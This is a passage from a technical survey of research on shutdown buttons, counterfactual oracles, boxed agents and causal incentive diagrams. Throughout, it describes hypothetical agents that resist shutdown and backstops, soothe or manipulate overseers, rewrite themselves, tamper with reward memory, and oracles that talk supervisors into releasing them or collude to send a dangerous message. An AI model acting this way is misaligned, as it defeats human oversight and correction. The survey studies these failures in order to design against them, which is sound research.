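The button's state now has the same probability whatever the agent chooses. But if people react to what the agent does, P(b | e) depends on how likely the agent is to take each action. The designer therefore supplies a second distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise. Taylor and Olah also use two distributions but require them to be the same. Armstrong compares their condition to a derivative: at a solution, a slight change in the agent's behaviour cannot improve the outcome if the button's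 probabilities stay fixed.

With a default distribution, the agent no longer has to mix its actions, but the choice of default can determine what it does. In the four-action game, if the default is to shut down immediately, this implies that the button won't be pressed, so the agent makes ten paperclips. If the default is to make ten paperclips, this implies that the button will certainly be pressed, so the agent shuts down. Armstrong suspected that his version might behave oddly, since no default is obviously the natural one.

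A comment on his note describes a case where the default does harm. Suppose the default policy is to act at random, and people would not press the button in response to random actions. The real agent acts quite differently and may well alarm people, but it remains confident that no one will press the button, so it puts no effort into checking it and could miss a real press. Under Taylor and Olah's condition, this error cannot arise, because the agent predicts presses from its own behaviour.

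A reply proposed updating the forecast at every step. The agent would take account of everything it had already done and treat only its next action as having no effect on the button. After doing something that might provoke a press, it would start to watch the button, although it would not have planned to. The same reply asked what would happen if such an agent typed a message to people one bit at a time, each time assuming that the next bit made no difference. The thread leaves this open, but the difficulty is that a message can persuade people even if no single bit of it does.

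The reply met two objections. First, the probability of a button press depends on everything the agent will do in the rest of the game, so a default for the next action alone is not enough. Second, the agent might have an incentive to modify itself. At an early step, it treats the button as an independent event with a given probability. It would therefore see a later version of itself that uses a different probability as mistaken, and would have a reason to rewrite itself to keep the original probability. Another participant suggested using a well-calibrated prediction of what the agent will do as the default, which comes close to the requirement that the two distributions match.

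A comment written three years after the note identified a more serious fault. The formula conditions on the state of the button instead of setting it, so the trick with the arm works again. The agent can buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. The weight P(b | e) on "no press" does not change, but the ticket has won in every world without a press. If the prize is worth 1,000, "no press" has weight ½, and a losing ticket makes shutdown no worse, the scheme adds 500 to the score, however unlikely the ticket was to win. Replacing b with do(b) in the formula restores the ticket's ordinary odds.

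### Giving each instruction a fixed weight

A designer can also choose the weights outright. Ryan Carey, who later co-wrote *Human Control*, examined this option in 2018. The agent considers each instruction it might receive and prepares to carry out the corresponding goal in a world adjusted so that it receives that instruction. With equal weights, it picks the policy π that maximises

½ E[U_N | do(no press), π] + ½ E[U_S | do(press), π]

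where U_N is again the utility function for its ordinary task and U_S the one for shutdown. Because the weights are constants, manipulating the overseer earns nothing. The agent also has a lasting reason to be able to notice a press and act on it, which the correction term of 2015 did not provide.

In the building-site example, the agent with the correction term left the halting code out of the machinery. With equal weights, including the code scores ½ × 99 + ½ × 5 = 52 and leaving it out scores ½ × 100 − ½ × 1,000 = −450, so the agent now includes it. But it still has no reason to maintain the wire to the button. A later proposal deals with this by setting the person's wish instead of the button.

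Weighting both outcomes equally leads the agent to make bad bets. Suppose a press is 99 percent likely. A coupon that pays a dollar if the button is not pressed is then worth about 1 cent, but the agent will pay up to 50 cents for it, because half its score comes from the world without a press. It can also prepare badly, since any resource it uses for the unlikely instruction is unavailable for the likely one. However, if it values the stakes equally under both utility functions, it refuses the bet of 50 against 1 that the agent with the correction term accepted.

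Researchers discussing the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper online had already found such bets in a similar design, which adds up the value of each goal under an intervention on the button. In their example, people are sure to press the button, and a stranger asks the agent for 1 unit of utility, promising 2 in return if a certain condition holds. If the condition is that people do not physically press the button, the agent can refuse. The intervention changes only the signal the agent receives, so even in the imagined world where the signal reads "not pressed", the agent still believes that someone pressed the button and that the stranger will not pay. But if the stranger promises to pay whenever the signal reads "not pressed", the agent expects payment in that imagined world and accepts. Anyone who can make credible promises that depend on the signal can therefore exploit the agent. The participants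 considered making the agent believe that nothing else in the world could depend on the signal, but one of them called this difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

Equal weights also give the agent a reason to resist backstops, the other measures its overseers keep ready in case the button fails. Suppose people are almost certain to press the button and plan to dismantle the agent afterwards. Half of the agent's score still comes from a world in which the button jams and the agent should continue its ordinary task. It couldn't do that if it were dismantled, so it has a reason to stop them. This is a serious fault in a shutdown design, because people are likely to need a backstop when the button hasn't worked.

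### Letting the weights follow the evidence

Both faults come from giving the world without a press the same weight after a finger has reached the button as before. Carey's second objective widens the intervention to include what the human does, h, as well as the state of the button, b:

Σ P(h, b) × E[U_b | do(h, b), π]

The sum is over every combination of h and b, where U_b is U_S if b is a press and U_N otherwise. The probabilities must not depend on the policy the agent is choosing, or the agent could again gain by shifting them. They can come from a fixed reference policy, for example.

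Among the combinations in which a finger is on the button, "press" now has 99 times the weight of "no press". When the agent sees the finger, it prepares mostly for shutdown, pays only about a cent for the coupon, and has little reason to prevent its disassembly. The same change would correct the agent's behavior in the coin example. If the variables under intervention included the coin, every combination with heads would also contain a press, and the agent would make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

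The incentive to fight backstops is smaller but remains. If finishing the task is worth 100, preventing disassembly has an expected gain of 50 under equal weights and 1 under these weights. The agent would therefore not prevent disassembly if doing so reduced its utility by 2, but it would if the reduction were only 0.2. Carey accepts that a superintelligent maximiser would probably prevent disassembly, and expects better behaviour only from systems that optimise less hard.

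The more serious problem is overconfidence. An agent whose weights follow its beliefs can become convinced that no one will press the button, and it then gives shutdown almost no weight in its plans. If its model of the world is faulty, it may believe this even while someone is reaching for the button, and it would then resist shutdown. Carey considers this objection fatal because a shutdown button is meant to stop a malfunctioning agent. In the building-site example, including the halting code is worthwhile only if the weight on a press is above roughly 0.001. An agent that mistakenly puts the probability of a press at 0.0001 leaves the code out.

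No amount of evidence about people's behaviour can lower an equal-weights agent's concern for shutdown. The learning agent becomes more sensible as it gathers good evidence, but it can lose its reason to obey if the evidence is misleading or if it misinterprets a sound observation.

### A minimum weight for shutdown

Carey's remedy, *lower-bounded counterfactual corrigibility*, lets the agent become certain that shutdown is coming, but never certain that it isn't. One way to formalize this is to give a share ε of the score to the case where the button is pressed, whatever the agent believes, and divide the rest according to its beliefs. If the agent assigns probability p to a press, that case has a total weight of ε + (1 − ε)p.

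The table compares the three objectives in four situations, with ε set to 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, and the coupons are based on the assumption that money is worth the same under both utility functions.

| Situation | Equal weights | Learned weights | Lower bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent pays for a dollar if no press comes, when a press is 99% likely (worth 1 cent) | 50 cents | 1 cent | 0.9 cents |
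| Expected gain from preventing disassembly, when a press is 99% likely | 50 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Net gain from including the halting code, when the agent mistakenly puts a press at 0.01% | 502 | −0.9 | 99.7 |
| Most the agent pays for a dollar if a press comes, when a press really is 0.01% likely (worth 0.01 cents) | 50 cents | 0.01 cents | 10 cents |

With the lower bound, the agent includes the halting code despite its mistaken belief, and it has little reason to fight the backstop. It still makes bad bets, but now mostly in one direction, because it overvalues anything that helps after a press and slightly undervalues anything that helps without one. A smaller ε reduces the losses from these bets but also weakens the protection. At ε = 0.0001, for example, the overconfident agent would leave the halting code out again.

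Carey conjectures that no design can avoid bad bets and also care about shutdown unconditionally. Suppose an agent's score is a weighted sum over counterfactual worlds, and the press always has a weight of at least ε. Whenever the true probability of a press is below ε, the agent will give up more to prepare for it than that probability justifies. Carey thinks the conflict may extend beyond weighted sums but does not prove it. He also considers an agent that scores each policy by its worst result under several probability distributions, such as its own beliefs and an even split between press and no press. That agent would still sacrifice a great deal of preparation for one instruction to do slightly better on the one it handles worse.

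How much the agent loses on bad bets depends on what shutdown requires. If the agent can shut down fully and reliably with the resources it already has, extra resources don't increase U_S, so the agent has no reason to give up too much for them. In an unstable environment with many other threats, keeping the shutdown mechanism working could take a lot of resources. Carey would therefore use the lower bound for goals that must never fail, such as shutting down. He would use learned weights for tasks that consume many resources, such as manufacturing tables, where an agent that merely avoids manipulating its instructions may be good enough. He expected more problems to emerge, because proposals in this area tended to have faults that nobody noticed at first.

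## Limiting what passes between a predictor and its readers (2017 to 2020)

The agents discussed so far act on the world directly, by making paperclips or jamming a button. An oracle, AI safety researchers' term for a system that only answers questions, can still influence its overseers because people read its answers and act on them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and perfectly confined, but at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest reward available. They mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the oracle player often persuaded the supervisor to release them.

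### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can do harm without trying to escape. In an invented example, people ask an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month. If they read a forecast below 50 percent, most depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20 percent chance of failing. If they read a forecast of 50 percent or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 95 percent. Forecasts of 20 percent and 95 percent are both self-confirming, because each is right once people have read it.

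Suppose the oracle minimises the expected squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. Its expected error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it forecasts 20 percent and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 if it forecasts 95 percent. It therefore announces 95 percent, which is an accurate forecast but probably causes the bank to fail.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who cannot affect the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes. In their example, the probability of a bank run after a forecast p is

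p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-confirming. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 percent. Announcing that a run is certain does better than either. The run then happens with probability 0.946, and the expected error is only 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore one that the oracle itself doesn't believe. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has such cases, even when only one self-confirming forecast exists.

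Training on past events does not reward a model for steering the outcomes it predicts, since a forecast cannot change the past. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model might come to steer anyway. For example, it might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition might favour the models that score best once deployed.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

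Armstrong and O'Rourke's first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, with a small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from people. This is an erasure event, E. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. In every other episode the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

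R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The oracle can be rewarded only when E happens, and nobody reads o in that case, so o cannot influence F. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle gets no reward, because people read it only after the episode has ended with a reward of 0.

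In the bank example, suppose the bank fails with probability 0.25 if nobody reads a forecast.

| Forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected squared error on answers people read | Expected squared error on erased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.048 | 0.678 |

An oracle that learns from the answers people read scores highest by answering 95 percent, while a counterfactual oracle scores highest by answering 25 percent. The erasure probability does not affect this ranking because it multiplies every score in the last column by the same factor.

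This is the method that Armstrong and O'Rourke elsewhere called effective disbelief, with a constant reward of 0 whenever people read the answer. The oracle can know that people will almost certainly read its answer and still gain nothing by influencing them. If a random draw after the oracle has answered determines whether people read the answer, the oracle also can't tell in advance which answers will count toward its reward. However much feedback it then receives, none of it shows how readers respond, because it all comes from episodes in which nobody read the answer.

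The drawback is that the oracle learns slowly. If the mechanism erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Erasing more answers speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer answers. The events the oracle forecasts must still take place after an erasure. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it even though nobody has seen the forecast. The automated scorer must also be impossible to manipulate.

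*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People then lose no real answers, but the oracle needs a model that correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads its answers. Learning from answers that people do read is also a problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

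The design can fail if an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and people put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle expects this, it forecasts a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and the two may influence events together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again after an erasure.

### When the unread world is the wrong one

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle can be wrong about what happens after people read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, a company made 70 percent of the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on answers that were erased before anyone read them, but not on the answers people read.

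If a company would make 6 without a forecast, the network learns to forecast 6, but announcing that forecast raises profits to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 would also be wrong, because profits would then rise to 8.88. The only self-confirming forecast is 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false, so the answer describes a world other than the reader's. This is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead to the predicted harm being prevented. If a forecast that assumes nobody will read it gives a dam a 30 percent chance of failing,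 and the owners read it and repair the dam, the forecast has been useful even though the chance of failure is now much lower.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose each reply from a list of answers that people believe could not lead to its release. If the list has 32 answers, each reply carries at most five bits. People can build the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

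This oracle can learn from every answer, because people read all of them and reward it afterwards. The reward can also depend on human judgement. For instance, to find the most promising research project, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

But limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent self-confirming forecasts. Suppose it can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the bank will fail, and depositors treat "yes" like a high forecast and "no" like a low one. "Yes" is then right 95 percent of the time, and "no" 80 percent. An oracle rewarded for being right answers "yes", so a single bit is enough to start the run. If the oracle had stayed silent, "no" would have been the better answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions for which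 the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies.

The cap on bits also limits only one answer at a time. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe, but need to pick one of 1,024 possibilities. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't score the first half until they have the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both gain if it leads to their release. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions could do the same. The design is safe only if people can check and reward each answer before asking the next question, and if the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question.

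Limiting what a system sends is different from limiting what it sees. The low-bandwidth oracle can see anything, but it must choose its answer from a short list, which restricts it even if it knows everything about its readers. The counterfactual oracle can send answers of any length, but its feedback comes only from episodes in which nobody read them. Withholding information about readers makes it harder for a system to learn how to influence them, but it doesn't help if the system can work this out from other data. Later work on causal influence diagrams formally examined how removing an observation affects an agent's incentives.

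### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use a physical barrier to separate an agent's rewards from its effects on the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The agent acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

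Suppose an episode has ten steps, and after the fourth the agent could persuade the operator to leave and give it control of a power station. The agent would have earned a reward of at most 4 by then, and it would earn nothing in the last six steps. Whatever the operator did outside would come too late to change those rewards. By staying on its task, the agent could earn up to 10.

The barrier protects the outside world, but not the operator's judgement. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give answers that seem correct to the operator, even if they are not. They suggest that if an answer proves faulty, a better-informed team could enter the room and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. The rule about the door also gives the agent a reason to keep the operator from leaving early. This is the familiar incentive to resist shutdown, but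 it is limited to one room and one episode.

The agent also has to learn what determines its reward, which creates a further difficulty. It could hypothesize that its reward is whatever the operator types, or that it is whatever number a certain memory cell contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well, and more ordinary feedback can't rule out the second. But under the second hypothesis, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

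Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a prior that favours world models with low memory requirements. A model that uses ℓ memory cells during an episode gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, needing 20 extra cells cuts a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million, other things being equal. Models in which outside events affect the current rewards should need more memory, because they have to track those events during the episode, while other models can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens.

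They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The agent plans with the model it considers most probable. Their safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that this model is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes so that the agent can learn. The probability of handing over to the mentor falls towards zero.

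The performance results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. The safety theorem also requires a true model among the hypotheses. It further assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that among above-median agents on a public leaderboard of test environments, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the assumption only loosely, because those agents weren't modelling a sealed room and the world outside it.

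The theorem does not establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door stops its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they have not proved this. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run, since the agent would have to simulate the whole world under many hypotheses.

### Predictors that compete

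People often consult a forecaster to help them choose what to do. If they ask what would happen under each option, the forecasts no longer have to account for how people will react to them. But the forecaster can then steer the choice by giving a false forecast for one of the options. Hudson, who later proposed making agents corrigible by changing their rewards, illustrates this with an earlier example by Othman and Sandholm. Option A leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen option's actual outcome. If it is honest, people choose A and it expects a score of −0.69. If it claims that A's probability is only 0.2, people choose B and it expects a better score, −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

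Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. For two predictors with forecasts p₁ and p₂, the first one's score is

s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome)

where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. Choosing an option with a more predictable outcome raises both terms equally, so neither predictor gains by steering people towards it. Suppose people believe the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor gives A a 0.2 chance of success and the other honestly gives it 0.5, people still choose A. The dishonest predictor then expects −0.92 − (−0.69) ≈ −0.22, and the honest one gains the same amount.

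Hudson proves that with this way of choosing, people take their preferred option and all predictors report honestly on it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. No other kind of scoring rule can achieve this if it treats all outcomes alike, which it must do if designers want to avoid specifying which outcomes are good. Unlike the two five-bit oracles, two such predictors cannot both raise their scores by working together, because their scores always add up to zero. They could still both gain from something outside the scoring system, such as being released.

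Hudson trained models directly on how their forecasts affected a decision-maker in a simulated environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models learned to steer the choice, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented both, even when the two forecasts came from slightly altered versions of the same model. The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities, and the experiments did not use real-world data. The options must also be specific enough, because a forecaster asked only which restaurant to visit can still influence what the diner orders there.

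### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, but acknowledges that its answers would affect the world through the people who use them. If it tried to maximise its long-term accuracy, for example, it might make the world more predictable. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to rule this out by restricting what the predictor learns from. It trains on a fixed set of data and must not be rewarded in training for the effects of its published predictions. Developers also must not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release. They may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

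The predictor is therefore supposed to know that its forecasts influence people. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, which can change the future but is no evidence about the past. Where Q is the predictor's estimate, a published probability q for an event y in context x should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q))

So q must still be the predictor's estimate after accounting for people reading q. In the bank example, both 20 and 95 percent satisfy the condition. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to separate software that follows explicit rules people can audit. It might choose 20 percent because fewer people would be harmed. If no forecast satisfies the condition, the software can publish one that comes close.

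Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured either for a real system. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or situations in which several predictors interact.

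Heitzig worries that any rule for choosing among self-confirming forecasts gives a capable system something to exploit. He would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, built by a fixed procedure. The oracle starts with the probability of the event if it gives no answer. It then adds any probability that would result from people acting on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. If depositors react to the highest number they read, the bank's set starts with 25 percent, gains 20 percent, and is then complete. The oracle reports "20 or 25 percent", and the bank's chance of failing is 20 percent.

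This set leaves out the self-confirming forecast of 95 percent. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-confirming forecast, and for the bank it gives 20, 25 and 95 percent. Depositors who react to the highest number would then start a run. The oracle has no choice under either version, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on which version the designer picks.

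## Causal diagrams that show when an incentive exists (2019 to 2021)

Each design so far came with its own argument that the agent gains nothing by influencing people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for checking whether a planned system has an incentive to do so, even when the designer doesn't know the exact probabilities involved. The method uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision, the things it affects and the agent's goal.

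These diagrams have three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. Utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. Chance nodes stand for everything else that can vary, such as the weather or a person's opinion. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence, but an arrow into a decision means the agent sees the variable before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop. To get a full model, the designer gives each chance and utility node a function that computes its value from the nodes pointing into it and an independent random factor. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy.

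In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and decides each morning whether to water his lawn with a sprinkler. He has read the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather influences the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler influences the grass.

In an example with invented numbers, sun and rain are equally likely and the forecast is right 80 percent of the time. The lawn is worth 10 to Mr Jones if he waters it in the sun or leaves it alone in the rain, 6 if he waters it in the rain, and 0 if he leaves it dry in the sun. Without a forecast, he would water every day and get 8 on average. Watering only when the forecast is for sun raises his average to 8.6.

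### Four incentives and their tests

A variable has *value of information* if seeing it before deciding would raise the agent's expected utility, with its other observations unchanged. The forecast is worth 0.6 to Mr Jones, and the newspaper's arrival is worth nothing. Seeing the weather itself would be worth another 1.4, because it would raise his average utility to 10.

An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances, even though the agent cannot revise its policy afterwards. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast and also on the weather, because a change in the weather changes the forecast he reads.

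*Value of control* concerns what the agent would gain if it could set a variable as it liked. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, quotes a definition of it as the most a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the variable. In symbols, X has positive value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

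where π is the agent's policy and g is a new rule for determining X from the variables that already influence it. Mr Jones would benefit from rain every day, which would give him 10. He would also benefit from control of the forecast, because he could make it perfectly accurate.

An *instrumental control incentive* exists only if the agent can influence the variable and gains utility by doing so. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent chose d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

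E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. Mr Jones has this incentive on the grass but not on the weather, because his sprinkler cannot affect the weather.

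The tests for these incentives depend on whether one variable carries information about another. Information can flow along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent knows a variable in the middle. If two arrows meet at a variable, information passes between their sources only if the agent knows that variable or one of its effects. An observation is useless if no path can carry information between it and any utility that the decision affects, once the agent knows its decision and its other observations.

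| Incentive | What the diagram must contain | Variables in Mr Jones's garden |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | After adding an arrow from the variable to the decision, the observation is not useless | Forecast, weather |
| Response incentive | After deleting the arrows from useless observations, a directed path from the variable to the decision | Forecast, weather |
| Value of control | After the same deletion, a directed path from the variable to a utility node | Forecast, weather, grass |
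| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node | Grass |

The value-of-information test applies only to variables that the decision does not influence, since the added arrow would otherwise create a loop.

The 2019 paper used only value of information and value of control, which it called observation and intervention incentives. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) found that these concepts predicted too many incentives. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so it would count as having an intervention incentive on that resignation despite being unable to cause it. The paper therefore introduced the response incentive and the control incentive, the second of which Everitt and Carey's group later renamed the instrumental control incentive.

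Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive in a diagram that fails the test, and completeness means that at least one choice produces it in any diagram that passes. The completeness proof for instrumental control incentives constructs such a choice. Each variable on the path from the decision to the utility copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent therefore chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead had the value that would follow from choosing 0, the utility would be 0.

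A missing path is therefore much more informative than a path. It rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while a path means only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be. Both results depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices about what the agent sees and maximises.

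### Blinding the agent or removing its stake

Everitt and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how removing an observation changes a program's incentives. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade, while gender has no effect on grades. The best predictor therefore responds to race through the school, but not to gender. If the university removes the program's access to the school, the response incentive on race disappears. However, race gains value of information, so the program would use race if some unexpected correlation revealed it.

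The same change has a different effect on an agent that is supposed to follow instructions. Consider a diagram with two decisions. The agent first sends its overseer a message, either plain or soothing, and later chooses whether to continue its work. The arrows are:

- from the message to the overseer's opinion, which is that the work should continue or that it should stop
- from the opinion to the instruction, "continue" or "stop"
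- from the instruction to the choice about the work, because the agent reads it
- from the message to the same choice, because the agent remembers what it sent
- from the message, the opinion and the choice about the work to the utility

Continuing is worth 100 if the overseer wants the work to continue, and stopping is worth 5 if the overseer wants it to stop. Going against the overseer's opinion is worth nothing. As in the first shutdown button example, the overseer wants to stop the work with probability 0.3, and a soothing message lowers that probability to 0.05 but reduces the agent's utility by 2.

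With every arrow in place, the agent has a response incentive on the instruction, so it obeys. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, so it first soothes the overseer, as in the earlier example. A designer could try to prevent this by cutting an arrow.

| Change to the diagram | Best result with a plain message | Best result with a soothing message | Does the agent obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
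| None | 71.5 | 93.25 | Yes, but it soothes the overseer first |
| Cut the arrow from instruction to agent | 70 | 93 | No, it cannot see the instruction |
| Cut the arrow from opinion to utility | 100 | 98 | No, it sees the instruction and ignores it |

If the agent can't see the instruction, it can't obey it, because no path leads from the instruction to its choice. The soothing also continues here, because the opinion still affects the utility directly. Once the opinion no longer affects the utility, the agent has no reason to soothe anyone. But the instruction is then useless to the agent, because continuing is worth 100 and stopping is worth 5 whatever the overseer says, so it continues.

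Connecting the instruction to the agent's power supply would force the agent to stop, but it would also create a new causal path from the overseer's opinion to the agent's utility, because the opinion would affect whether the work continues. The agent would again have an incentive to placate the overseer.

A designer who wants an obedient agent therefore needs it to have a response incentive and no incentive to control the opinion. Everitt and colleagues note that a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable for this reason. But this incentive guarantees only that the agent reacts to the button in some way, which could include working faster when told to stop. Carey and Everitt later introduced a stricter condition, shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to shut down when it should.

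The theorems cover one decision at a time, so applying them to this diagram means holding the agent's other decision fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that this can mislead, since policies usually adapt to one another. Their example is an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor maximises the critic's score, and no path leads from its action through the state of the world to that score, so by the single-decision test it has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor still behaves as though it were trying to control the state.

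### Predicting clicks from the original opinion

The dilemma arises because the same opinion gives the agent a reason both to listen to people and to manipulate them. Carey and colleagues avoid this in a different setting by separating the opinion people held before the agent acted from the one they hold afterwards. They consider a program that chooses posts for a social media user to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. It might show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

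The proposed remedy is to reward the program for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Then no path leads from the posts through the changed opinions to the utility. The program still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that the user would have liked. Later work developed this idea into path-specific objectives, which count only some of the paths from an action to the utility.

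An example by Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, shows the benefit. The program offers a user links to five posts, one after another. At each link the user either clicks or leaves, which ends the sequence. A user clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. The first post about pandas gets a click with probability only 0.4, but anyone who reads it comes to like pandas so much that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97. A program that maximises real clicks shows pandas. If it instead predicts clicks from the user's original opinion, it uses a probability of 0.4 for every panda link, expects only about 0.66 clicks, and so shows cats.

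The same substitution would help with the soothing message. If the utility depends on what the overseer wanted before reading the message, a plain message has an expected utility of 71.5, because the instruction then matches that original wish. Soothing lowers the expected utility to 70 + 0.05 × 5 − 2 = 68.25, since the agent wrongly continues whenever it has talked the overseer out of stopping. This agent has reason both to obey and to leave the overseer's judgement alone. But it would keep serving the original wish even if the overseer later changed their mind for a good reason, such as seeing the agent cause an accident. The museum robot that ignored the guard had a similar fault.

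### When another variable stands in for the opinion

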